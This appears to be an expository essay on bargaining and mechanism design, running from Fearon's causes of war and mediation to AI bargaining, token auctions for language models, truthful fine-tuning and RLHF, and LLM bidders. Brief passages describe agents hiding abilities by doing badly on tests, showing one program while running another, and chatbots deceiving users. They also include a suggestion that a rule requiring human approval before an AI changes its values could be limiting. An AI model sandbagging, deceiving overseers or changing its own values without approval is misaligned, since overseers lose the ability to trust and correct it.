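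Each side wants a better deal, so neither freely shares what it knows. If false claims carry no penalty, a weak side will make whichever claim brings the best offer, so the claims carry no information. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because Germany's leaders had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a side has to do something that a weaker side would not risk, such as mobilising troops, but doing so can itself make war more likely.

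A side can also gain by hiding its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own largely untested army. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but Russia saw no need to. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct Russia's estimate because the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed.

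### One conflict in numbers

Suppose again that the resource is worth 1 and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A is strong with probability 1/4, and only A knows whether it is. A wins a fight 80% of the time if it is strong and 40% if it is weak.

| | A is strong | A is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff from fighting | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B's payoff from fighting | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

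If B knew A's strength, the two could always agree. A strong A would get between 0.7 and 0.9, and a weak A between 0.3 and 0.5. But a peaceful share is worth the same to A whether A is strong or weak. If no claim ever led to a fight, A would always make the claim that brought the largest share, so a weak A would have to get as much as a strong one. A strong A needs at least 0.7, which leaves B at most 0.3. B would refuse that because it expects 0.4 from fighting, so peace can't be guaranteed.

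If B can make one final offer, it chooses between 0.7 and 0.3. A always accepts 0.7, which leaves B with 0.3. Only a weak A accepts 0.3, but offering it gives B an average of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55. B therefore offers 0.3, and they fight 25% of the time.

A mechanism can reduce this figure by making claims of strength risky. Suppose a claim of weakness gives A a share *w*, and a claim of strength leads to a fight with probability *π* and otherwise gives A a share *x*. The mechanism has to meet five constraints:

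1. A strong A takes part: *x* must be at least 0.7, and a higher *x* would only make lying more attractive, so *x* = 0.7.
2. A weak A is honest: *w* ≥ 0.3*π* + 0.7(1 − *π*) = 0.7 − 0.4*π*.
3. A strong A is honest: it gets 0.7 from an honest claim, so *w* can't be above 0.7.
4. A weak A takes part: *w* ≥ 0.3.
5. B takes part: 0.75(1 − *w*) + 0.25[0.3(1 − *π*) + 0.1*π*] ≥ 0.4.

With the smallest *w* that keeps a weak A honest, the left side of the last constraint becomes 0.3 + 0.25*π*. It reaches 0.4 when *π* = 0.4, so *w* = 0.54. A claims strength a quarter of the time, and 40% of those claims lead to a fight, so the chance of a fight is 10%. It can't be lower, because sending some claims of weakness to conflict as well would require a higher *π*.

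| Rule | Strong A | Weak A | B | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fight | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 100% |
| A always gets 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 (refuses) | 0% |
| B's best single offer | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Claims of strength risk a fight | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 10% |

B has no reason to propose the last rule. B's payoff, 0.3 + 0.25*π*, rises with the chance of a fight, and at *π* = 1 the rule is the same as B's single offer. Raising *π* from 0.4 to 1 destroys another 0.03 of value on average but cuts A's information rent by 0.18.

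### When any rules can guarantee peace

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, use the revelation principle to derive results that hold for every possible bargaining procedure. They assume that agreements are voluntary, meaning that either side can reject a settlement and fight, even after seeing the terms and working out what they reveal about the other side.

If the sides know each other's strength but not each other's costs of fighting, an arbitrator can always keep the peace by proposing to give A a share equal to its chance of winning and B the rest. Both sides will accept, however little a fight would cost them. If costs may be as low as zero, every procedure that guarantees peace must give each side, on average, a share equal to its chance of winning, whatever its costs. A side can therefore benefit from having lower costs only under rules that carry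 some risk of war.

Private strength is a bigger obstacle. The strongest possible A and the strongest possible B each estimate A's chance of winning without knowing the other's type. Fey and Ramsay prove that some procedure guarantees peace if the total cost of fighting is at least A's estimate minus B's, and that none does if the cost is smaller. In the worked example, a strong A expects to win 80% of the time, while B, which has only one type, thinks A will win 50% of the time. The difference is 0.3 and the total cost is only 0.2, so no procedure guarantees peace. If fighting cost each side 0.15, a strong A would need 0.65 and B would need 0.35, so they could agree. At the original cost, an outsider could keep the peace by paying 0.1, enough to give A 0.7 and B 0.4.

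Two traders who both know that a sale would benefit them can always complete it under the right rules. Two sides in a conflict, A and B, both know that peace would benefit them, but this doesn't guarantee that any rules can secure it, because A's strength also changes what B would get by fighting. B can only estimate that payoff by averaging over A's possible strengths. The strongest A knows that the estimate is too high, and demands a share that reflects its actual strength.

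High costs of fighting make peace possible but don't ensure it. Fey and Ramsay discuss a model by Reed in which only one side knows the odds of winning and the other makes a single final offer. If the informed side's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 80%, some procedure guarantees peace once the total cost of fighting reaches 0.2. The final offer guarantees peace only once the cost reaches 0.4, because at lower costs the side making the offer would rather ask for more and risk a fight.

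### Mediators without the power to enforce

The 10% mechanism has a weakness that the five constraints don't capture. Once A has admitted to being weak, B is due 0.46 but could get 0.5 by fighting. B accepts the mechanism in advance because it gets 0.4 on average, but somebody has to hold B to the result after A's admission.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, show that a mediator who can only make recommendations can prevent as many fights as an arbitrator who can enforce them. The mediator hears each side in private and sometimes hides the fact that one of them is weak. In the worked example, the mediator could treat A's claims as follows:

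- If A claims to be weak, recommend that it get 0.7 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 otherwise. This averages 0.54, as before.
- If A claims to be strong, recommend 0.7 with probability 0.6 and otherwise quit, which leads to a fight.

B has no reason to reject either recommendation. If the mediator recommends 0.5, B knows that A is weak, but it gets 0.5 whether it accepts or fights. If the mediator recommends 0.7, A is equally likely to be strong or weak, because 0.25 × 0.6 and 0.75 × 0.2 are both 0.15. B would then average 0.3 by fighting, the same as it gets by accepting. The chance of a fight is still 10%.

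Fights would be more likely if A had to make its claim directly to B instead of confidentially. A weak A that admitted its weakness could then keep at most 0.5, because B would fight if A kept more. To deter a weak A from lying, claims of strength would have to lead to a fight at least half the time, which would raise the overall chance of a fight to 12.5%.

In Hörner and colleagues' model, each side's strength is private. Suppose a fight shrinks the resource from 1 to 0.8, a strong side takes 80% of what remains from a weak one, and equally matched sides each take half. Each side is strong with probability 1/2. A strong side then expects 0.52 from fighting and refuses an equal split. At best, an arbitrator lets 57% of the conflicts between two strong sides lead to a fight, or 14% of all conflicts. When only one side is strong, the arbitrator gives it 0.597, but a strong side that knew its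 opponent was weak would expect 0.64 from fighting. A mediator can instead recommend 0.64 for the strong side 69% of the time and an equal split otherwise. A strong side that hears "equal split" doesn't know whether its opponent is weak and expects 0.5 from fighting. If the chance of being strong were above 58%, both sides would always accept an equal split and no mediator would be needed.

Third parties mediated 30% of international crises from 1918 to 2001 and 46% of those from 1990 to 2001, according to figures cited by Hörner and colleagues. They find that mediation beats one or two rounds of simple direct talks when fighting is very costly or the sides are very uncertain about each other. Earlier work by Fey and Ramsay found no such advantage for a mediator's private meetings with each side. Hörner and colleagues say this is because only the cost of fighting was private in that work.

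The mediator must be able to commit to quitting. In the worked example, it quits only when A has claimed to be strong, so B then knows that A is strong, and both would rather settle on 0.7 or more for A than fight. If they expected to reopen talks after the mediator quit, a weak A could claim strength without risk, and the mechanism would fail. A mediator that wants peace is tempted to continue. A program with published rules might be more reliable about quitting than a diplomat, but it couldn't stop the two sides from talking elsewhere.

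### Deals that a side cannot promise to keep

Fearon's other explanation for war applies even when neither side has private information. Suppose whichever side attacks first wins 65% of the time. With costs of 0.1, each side expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both that much. An even split would be better for both than a war in which they attack at the same time, but neither can trust the other to respect it. Fearon thinks the advantage of striking first is seldom this large in practice, and that a smaller advantage usually makes war more likely by narrowing the range of stable splits.

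A shift in strength can have a similar effect. Suppose A and B must divide a resource worth 1 in each of two periods. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win 20% of the time now and 90% of the time in the second period. B would then expect nothing from a fight, so A could demand the whole resource. Even if A gives up everything in the first period, B gets only 1 in total, but it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 from attacking immediately. Both would do better if A could bind itself to leave B 0.8 in each period. B would get 1.6 and A would get 0.4, compared with the 0.3 that A expects from an immediate war. Without that commitment, B attacks now to avoid the settlement it would have to accept later. Fearon notes that a rising side may therefore want to give away some of the sources of its new strength.

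### Proving strength without losing it

AI agents may be able to prove things that states can only claim. For example, A could let a program that both sides trust inspect its code and hardware and report whether it is strong. If the inspection is free and B makes the offers, B gives 0.7 to an A that proves its strength and 0.3 to one that doesn't. They never fight, and B averages 0.6. A weak A does much worse than it would with a mediator, because failing to prove its strength reveals that it is weak.

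But a strong A gets 0.7 with or without the proof, so it has no reason to risk providing it, and the risk may be large. Suppose A is strong because it has found a flaw in B's defences. If A shows B the flaw, B can fix it. A's chance of winning then falls to 40%, and B needs to offer only 0.3.

A can protect itself by showing its evidence only if B has first bound itself to give, say, 0.75 to an A that proves to be strong. A strong A then gains 0.05, and B averages 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.55 from its best single offer. B's promise has to be binding because, once B has seen and fixed the flaw, it could get 0.5 by fighting instead of the 0.25 it promised to accept.

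An inspector could keep the details from B and report only that A is strong. Even that may reveal too much, since B would then know there is a flaw to look for. If a trusted observer had told Russia in 1904 that Japan was stronger than it seemed, Russia could have reinforced its troops without knowing anything about Japan's plans.

### Programs that read each other

Conditional disclosure requires binding commitments, and so would any solution to surprise attacks and shifting strength. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that an AI could make such commitments by acting through subagents whose instructions others can audit.

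DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published by the Center in June 2026, models how agents with this ability might bargain. Each agent chooses a program to bargain for it, and that program can take the other agent's program into account. In his example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two programs disagree. Bob then does badly with a program that gives in to pressure and better with one that provably insists on half. If his program insists on 70%, they fight.

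Before the programs interact, the agents can make partial commitments, such as a promise never to accept less than half. They can also choose what to learn about each other. An agent that can't yet commit might stop listening so that the other can't gain by committing first. But the other may do the same, and then neither will learn in time that their demands conflict. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium.

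The Center gives a simpler example of the same danger. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in the demand before either sees the other's, nothing can then prevent a fight, so the ability to make commitments can cause conflicts as well as prevent them.

Commitments also have to be credible. Reading an agent's program is useful only if that program will make the decisions, and the agent could show one program while running another. DiGiovanni assumes that commitments are credible, although he expects that some real ones will not be fully credible.

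### Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

If agents can't be sure of agreeing, they may still be able to make disagreement cheaper. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which credits the idea to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes two examples:

- **Simulated conflict.** The agents bargain as they would have done anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one.
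- **Surrogate goals.** An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about some new goal than about the agent's own. For example, the successor might care about preserving a worthless digital token. Anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten the token, and if they carry out the threat, the agent loses nothing that it originally valued.

Unlike random refusal, these methods don't require an agent to decide what a fair share is. In the 60% example, suppose the AIs are equally strong and a war would reduce each one's payoff by 0.3. On average, each would get 0.2 from a real war and 0.5 from a simulated one. Simulation could help even when agents disagree about the odds. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60% chance, both expect to gain 0.1 by simulating the fight, provided they trust the simulation.

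An agent might still refuse to take part. The Center's main worry is that the other side will bargain harder once failure would hurt it less. The agent could join only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been if the agent had stayed out. The Center calls this condition participation independence, but it isn't clear that this is enough. The other side could demand 60% whether or not the agent takes part, but only because it expected the agent to take part when it set its demand. If it had known the agent would stay out, it might have demanded 50%. The two sides could also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fail to agree on one.

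According to the Center, DiGiovanni and co-authors showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents will choose a common scheme that leaves each no worse off than if it had given in completely. For example, two AIs that both demanded 60% would each get at least 40%. The result assumes that the agents commit independently, don't expect to be punished for taking part, and can each verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances.

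The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use such schemes, but it worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval, which would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when it couldn't reach anyone.

DiGiovanni's 2026 model leaves out private information. He expects real agents to have it, but doesn't think it generally changes which interventions against AI conflict are most promising, and gives safe Pareto improvements as an example. The worked example suggests private strength can at least make these improvements harder to carry out. Suppose A and B agree to simulate their fights, so that fighting destroys nothing. If B still offers 0.3 and only a strong A refuses, a strong A gets 0.8 and B's average rises from 0.55 to 0.575. But a weak A can now expect 0.4 from a simulated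 fight, so it will refuse 0.3 as well. B then averages at most 0.5, which is less than the 0.55 it got when the fights were real.

B should therefore join only if it can be sure that a weak A will keep accepting 0.3. Reading A's program may not be enough, because the program's decision depends on A's strength, which B can't observe. The simulation also requires A's true strength, since a weak A that passed for strong would win 80% of the simulated fights instead of 40%. If a trusted inspector can report A's strength, B can base its offer on that report, and in this example they will never need the simulation.

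## Bidding for influence over a language model's output

Agents sometimes compete to influence something they will all share. Two advertisers may each want the same chatbot reply to mention their brand, or two hospitals may want to train one model around different priorities.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) used these probabilities to represent what an agent wants. In their token auction, each agent supplies a language model and a bid. At every step, the auctioneer combines the models' probabilities according to the bids, draws the next token and charges the agents. Combining the models allows a joint advertisement for an airline and a resort, which a language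 model can easily write. Letting the highest bidder write the whole text would be simpler but would rule this out.

### The linear rule

The simplest way to combine the models is to average their probabilities for each token *t*, weighted by the bids:

*q*(*t*) = Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*t*) / Σᵢ *b*ᵢ.

Suppose there are two possible tokens. Agent A wants the first one to appear with probability 0.9 and bids 2, while agent B wants it to appear with probability 0.2 and bids 1. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the bids, gives the first token a probability of (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2)/3 = 2/3. The auctioneer can get the same result by choosing A two thirds of the time and B one third, then drawing the token from the chosen agent's model. Dütting and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, a model trained on all the agents' data, weighted by their bids, would also produce these probabilities.

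An agent's model shows which distribution the agent likes best, but not how it ranks the others. An agent whose ideal is 60% on the first token and 40% on the second might prefer 50/50 to 80/20 because 50/50 is closer to its ideal, or prefer 80/20 because 80/20 favours the first token. But it should prefer 70/30 to 80/20, since both give the first token too much weight and 80/20 gives it more. Dütting and colleagues assume only that when two distributions differ from an agent's ideal in the same direction, the agent prefers the closer one.

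"Mechanism Design for Large Language Models" asks for two properties in an auction. An agent should pay more if, and only if, it gets a better output distribution. And if one bid gives an agent a better distribution than another bid would against some rival bids, it should never give a worse one against other rival bids. The paper proves that any auction with both properties is equivalent, after relabelling the bids, to one in which a higher bid never moves the distribution away from the bidder's ideal.

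To see why honest bidding requires this, suppose an agent gains *v* for each unit of probability that moves to the tokens it wants more of. A bid of *b* moves *x*(*b*) and costs *z*(*b*) on average. Agents with values *v* and *v*′ must not gain by copying each other's bids, so

*vx*(*v*) − *z*(*v*) ≥ *vx*(*v*′) − *z*(*v*′) and *v*′*x*(*v*′) − *z*(*v*′) ≥ *v*′*x*(*v*) − *z*(*v*).

Adding these gives (*v* − *v*′)(*x*(*v*) − *x*(*v*′)) ≥ 0. An agent with a higher value, and therefore a higher honest bid, must move the result at least as far as an agent with a lower value.

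The linear rule passes this test, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't. Suppose one agent wants three tokens to have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another wants 50%, 10% and 40%. With equal bids, the logarithmic rule gives the first token 56%, although both agents want 50%. An agent that raises its bid from zero to match the other's therefore moves the first token's probability away from the value it wants.

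### Paying the critical bid

If a higher bid always helps the agent who makes it, the auctioneer can charge each agent the lowest bid that would have changed the token, as in a second-price auction. In the example, the auctioneer can draw a number *r* uniformly between 0 and 1 and choose the second token if its probability is above *r*. That probability is 0.8 if A bids nothing and 1/3 if A bids 2.

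- If *r* = 0.2, the second token appears despite A's bid, so A pays nothing.
- If *r* = 0.5, the first token appears. A would have needed to bid at least 0.75 for this, so it pays 0.75.
- If *r* = 0.9, the first token would have appeared without A's bid, so A pays nothing.

An agent's average payment is the integral of *x*(*b*) − *x*(*b*′) over all bids *b*′ from 0 to its own bid *b*. Per token, A pays about 0.30 on average and B about 0.10. If A values each unit of probability at 2, its average gain after paying is 0.63, and no other bid would give it a larger one.

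Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the auction on a custom version of Google's Bard, with one agent advertising an airline and the other a resort. Under the linear rule, the sample texts mentioned both when the airline's bid was between 40% and 75% of the total, and only one outside that range. Under the logarithmic rule, they mentioned both only at 45% and 50%. When the agents advertised two competing hotels, the text generated under the linear rule sometimes mixed up their names and produced a hotel that didn't exist. The combined text was usually readable, but the demonstration didn't test how agents would bid.

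### Overstating what a model wants

The payments reward honest bidding but don't stop an agent from misreporting its distribution. If A claims to want the first token with certainty, that token appears with probability (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2)/3 = 0.73, which is closer to A's real target of 0.9. A's average payment rises from 0.30 to 0.35, but its gain after paying still rises from 0.63 to 0.72.

B can also exaggerate, by claiming it never wants the first token. If both exaggerate, the probability returns to 2/3, but A now pays 0.43 and B pays 0.14. Both are worse off than if both had been honest, but either would do even worse by being honest alone.

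Dütting and colleagues rule out misreported probabilities by assuming that every agent's model is public knowledge and that the auctioneer can query it. They argue that language models are so opaque that an agent would struggle to find a misreport that leads to a text it prefers. But the agents in their demonstration shared one base model and differed only in the prompt, so an agent could try to exaggerate by writing a pushier prompt.

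In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) consider the token auction easy to manipulate if agents can misreport their models. They also point out that an airline might pay for every word of a sentence recommending cheap flights, then lose the auction for the token that would have named the airline. A later "not" could also reverse the meaning of the text it had paid for.

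### Choosing among whole replies

Soumalias and colleagues' own auction, MOSAIC, avoids this problem by choosing among complete replies. The platform generates a list of candidates, and each advertiser reports a value *r*ᵢ(*y*) for every candidate *y*. The platform then returns one candidate at random, with probability proportional to

[chance that the reference model writes *y* / chance that the generating model writes *y*] × exp(Σᵢ *r*ᵢ(*y*)/τ).

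The reference model is the one the platform would use without advertisers. The constant τ sets how close the result stays to that model's replies. As the number of candidates grows, the method approaches the distribution that maximises the advertisers' total value minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

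Soumalias and colleagues reject the ordinary VCG mechanism because it needs the exact optimum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute, and it may stop being truthful if the platform settles for less. They use a condition that Jean-Charles Rochet published in 1987 to find payments that work for any list of candidates. After paying, an honest advertiser *i* has an expected gain of

τ ln Σ_*y* *π*₋ᵢ(*y*) exp(*r*ᵢ(*y*)/τ),

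where *π*₋ᵢ(*y*) is the chance that the platform would have returned *y* without that advertiser. This gain rises with the advertiser's value for a reply at a rate equal to the chance of getting that reply. The same condition determined an honest buyer's gain in the trade of a single item.

For example, suppose τ = 1 and the reference model generates the list of candidates, which contains two replies it is equally likely to write. The first reply is worth 2 to A and the second is worth 1 to B. The platform returns the first reply 73% of the time, so A expects a value of 1.46, pays 0.46 and gains 1. If A claims a value of 4 instead, the chance of the first reply rises to 95%, but A pays 1.07 and gains only 0.83.

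A's presence lowers the chance of B's reply from 73% to 27%, and A's payment of 0.46 equals B's resulting loss. For a fixed list, the payment therefore works like a VCG payment that also counts any change in the platform's penalty for departing from the reference model. Because of that penalty, A would pay 0.33 even if it were the only advertiser.

The guarantee is truthfulness in expectation, because the final reply is drawn at random. It covers the values advertisers report, but not the descriptions they supply to help the platform generate candidate replies. Soumalias and colleagues suggest requiring those descriptions to be accurate and easy to check.

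Participation is voluntary only in a limited sense. An advertiser that values every candidate at zero or more never expects a loss, but one that dislikes most candidates may expect one. Even that advertiser does at least as well as it would by staying out, by the formula above, provided the list of candidates stays the same.

In their main experiments, Soumalias and colleagues used the small open model Llama-2-7b and two advertisers, with 50 user questions and 25 random seeds for each question. When the prompt included the advertisers' descriptions, 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to their estimate of the ideal distribution, and even four did better than 20 written without the descriptions. Running the auction took about as much computation as five ordinary queries. The experiments measured results under honest reports, so the claim that advertisers don't gain by lying rests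 on the proof.

### Misreported rewards in fine-tuning

Agents may also want to influence a model's behaviour permanently. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model, often with a reward function that scores its replies. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, studied a provider that fine-tunes one model for several groups. Each group reports its size and its reward function, and the provider maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

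The provider puts all the reward functions on a common scale, but a group can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose the model can give two replies, which are equally likely at first. Group A values them at 1 and 0.5, and group B values them at 0.5 and 1. Each group has one member, and the penalty is half the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If both groups are honest, the replies remain equally likely and each group gets 0.75 on average. If A claims that the second reply is worth nothing to it, the first appears 73% of the time, which raises A's average to 0.87 and lowers B's to 0.63.

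Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group gains by understating the value of the reply it likes least, whatever the other groups report. The proof requires that the group place some value on every reply but prefer some to others, and that every reply keep some chance of appearing after training.

Their remedy is to charge each group for the loss it causes, as in VCG, with the penalty counted as part of the total. In the example, A then pays 0.06 if it is honest and 0.23 if it lies, and the extra 0.17 is more than the 0.12 it gains by lying. For the standard penalties, the payment is unique up to an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the provider's record of each reward is off by at most *ε*, a group of *w* members can gain at most 2*wε* by misreporting its rewards.

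Calculating the exact payments requires one extra training run per group, to find what the model would have been without that group. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during training, but a group's report affects those versions, so truthfulness is no longer guaranteed. The provider can also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the mechanism truthful but may require paying some groups instead of charging them.

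Sun and colleagues tested the payments with two groups and versions of Llama 2 7B. In one test, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted humour; in another, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. Training a new model for every report would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers chose from a fixed set of blends of single-goal models they had already trained. A group got a better model for its purposes by inflating its size or exaggerating how much its goal differed from the other group's. With the payments, honesty was best in every case. But the researchers chose these two kinds of lie themselves and did not have agents search for better ones.

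### Human feedback without payments

Developers often learn a reward function by asking people (labellers) which of two replies they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what a developer can achieve when labellers want to influence the result and the developer can't charge them.

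In one of their examples, two labellers judge replies by two features. The first cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Reply *a* has half a unit of each feature, and reply *b* has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers are honest, *a* has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike feature 2 as much as it likes feature 1. The apparent value of *a* then falls to 0.5, so the developer's method chooses *b*. The first labeller gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

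In extreme cases, a single strategic labeller can destroy nearly all the value by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters little to anyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with *k* labellers, any truthful method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value in the worst case, however many comparisons the labellers make. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a truthful method must either follow one labeller or choose between two replies fixed in advance.

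Suppose each of ten labellers has a favourite reply that is worth 1 to that labeller and nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. Following any one labeller, even one drawn at random, yields a total of 1, but the compromise would yield 9.9.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do better by also assuming that the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of the others. Their method estimates how much each labeller values each feature and takes the median across labellers. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. If the estimates were exact, this would amount to a majority vote on whether to have as much or as little of each feature as possible, so a labeller that already wants more humour couldn't change the vote by exaggerating how much it wants.

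Because the estimates aren't exact, a small incentive to lie remains. The upper limit on the gain from lying is proportional to √(*d*/*n*) for *d* features and *n* comparisons per labeller, so quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The comparisons must also cover every kind of behaviour the method might choose, because a lie could lead it to choose any of them.

One part of the limit on lost value shrinks as the number of labellers grows, but the other is proportional to *k*√(*d*/*n*), so a larger group needs more comparisons from each member. The result depends on the median preference settling near the average as more labellers join. If two thirds of labellers slightly favour jokes and one third strongly object, the median favours jokes however large the group is, even if the average is against them.

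The table compares what each method achieves.

| Method | Agents report | Payments | Can lying pay? | Loss of value | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token auction | A bid | Yes | Not about the bid, but about the model if it is private | No bound | Sample advertisements |
| MOSAIC | Values for candidate replies | Yes | Not on average | Vanishes with more candidates | Tests with honest reports |
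| Payments for fine-tuning | Rewards and group size | Yes | No, or by at most 2*wε* with errors | None if training finds the optimum | Tests of two kinds of lie |
| Any truthful method using feedback | Comparisons | No | No | In the worst case, at least 1 − 1/*k* of the best total | None, a theorem |
| Median of estimated preferences | Comparisons | No | Slightly | Shrinks with more labellers and data, under added assumptions | None, theorems |

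### Conversations with several steps

In a short note, *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár describes several chatbots that jointly control a conversation with a user. Each has a private reward that depends on how the conversation ends, and some may want to mislead the user. Huszár asks whether a bidding process could make it rational for each chatbot to reveal its true value for every possible next reply, including the reply's effects on the rest of the conversation. He mentions VCG as a related idea but doesn't propose an answer.

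Running VCG separately at each step doesn't work. Suppose two chatbots, A and B, can choose between two openings:

| Opening | Ending | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X1 | 10 | 0 |
| X | X2 | 0 | 8 |
| Y | Y1 | 7 | 2 |

The highest total is 10, from opening X and ending X1. If the chatbots value each opening by the ending with the highest total, A bids 10 for X and 7 for Y, and B bids 0 for X and 2 for Y. X wins by 10 to 9. A pays 2 because B bid 2 more for Y than for X, then pays another 8 to get X1 instead of X2, so it gains nothing. If A had bid only 7 for X, Y would have won, and A would have gained 7 without paying.

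Charging a single payment for the whole conversation restores the incentive to be honest. B could get 8 if A were absent, so A pays 8 for X1 and gains 2. If A lied to get Y, it would pay 6 and gain only 1. But the operator would need to compare every possible conversation in advance, including the user's replies, which is even harder than finding the best single text.

Honest bids wouldn't by themselves protect the user. If deceiving the user is worth 10 to one chatbot and the others would pay only 9 in total to prevent it, VCG selects the deception. The mechanism must also count the user's interests, for instance as another participant's values or through a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The payments encourage honest bids only if the chatbots' rewards account for them.

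Agents that carry out tasks raise a further problem, because they act on their own after making a report. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, October 2026), a theoretical paper, models this over many periods. In each period, an agent privately knows its goals, abilities and beliefs. It reports to a designer, may then learn something new, and chooses an action that the designer may not see. The designer can reward the agent, restrict its access to tools, or change what it is allowed to do later. The rules must make the agent report honestly and follow the recommended action, even though it could lie and then take a different action.

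Tian proves a version of the revelation principle for this setting and also allows for reports that the designer can partly check. An agent can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. In the proof about trading one item, each type could imitate the other, which gave both a lower and an upper limit on its information rent. When imitation works in only one direction, one of those limits disappears, and the designer may have to leave the agent an extra rent.

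Hidden actions differ in that they limit which behaviour the designer can obtain at all. In one of Tian's examples, the distortion caused by the agent's initial private information shrinks by a constant factor each period, so the designer has a reason to grant autonomy in stages. The distortion caused by hidden actions may not shrink, so the agent's autonomy need not grow steadily. Better monitoring gives the designer more options, but disclosing everything it reveals isn't always best.

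## Language-model agents in auctions and matching markets

A truthful mechanism gives an agent no reason to lie, but the agent has to recognise this, and people often don't. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with second-price auctions in which about half the bidders played the best strategy and about 40% bid more than the item was worth to them. Researchers have run similar tests on language models.

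### Bids in second-price auctions

Albayaydh and Zhao gave three bidders values of 40, 65 and 90 and ran the auction 30 times with each of two models. The item always went to the agent that valued it at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid honestly every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B bid exactly 90 only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

These errors didn't affect who won or the price, since every winning bid was above the runner-up's value of 65 and a winner's own bid doesn't set its price. They would have mattered with a closer rival. An agent that bid 75 would have missed a gain of 10 against a rival bid of 80, and an agent that bid 100 would have won at a loss of 5 against a rival bid of 95. On average, small errors cost little. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, an agent that bids its value of 90 gains 40.5 on average, and bidding 5 too high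 or too low reduces this by only 0.125.

The sample is so small that even 30 honest bids out of 30 are compatible with a true honesty rate of about 90%, and the bids all come from repeats of one auction. Llama 4 Scout looked less honest at first because the researchers' software read the first number in each reply as the bid instead of the last.

Other models make larger errors. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four models in auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 below its value, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. If all three bidders bid $5.30 too low, the item would still go to the agent that values it most, but the seller would lose about a fifth of its average revenue.

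Zhu and colleagues chose these older models because they still make mistakes, and reported that more capable models are already close to truthful. Shah and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly in line with theory when each bidder knew its own value.

### Making honesty easier to recognise

A seller can run a second-price auction as an ascending clock. The price rises in steps, each bidder decides at every step whether to stay, and the last one left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. The best strategy is to stay until the price reaches one's value.

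The clock makes this strategy easier to see. Suppose the block of computing time is worth 10 to A and the price has reached 8. Leaving now gives A nothing, while staying until the price reaches 10 can't make it worse off. In a sealed auction, A might notice that a bid of 8 could win at a price of 1 and gain 9, while an honest bid could lose and gain nothing. To see that the honest bid is safe, A has to compare both bids against the same rival bids. Economists call a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if the worst result of following the honest strategy is always at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

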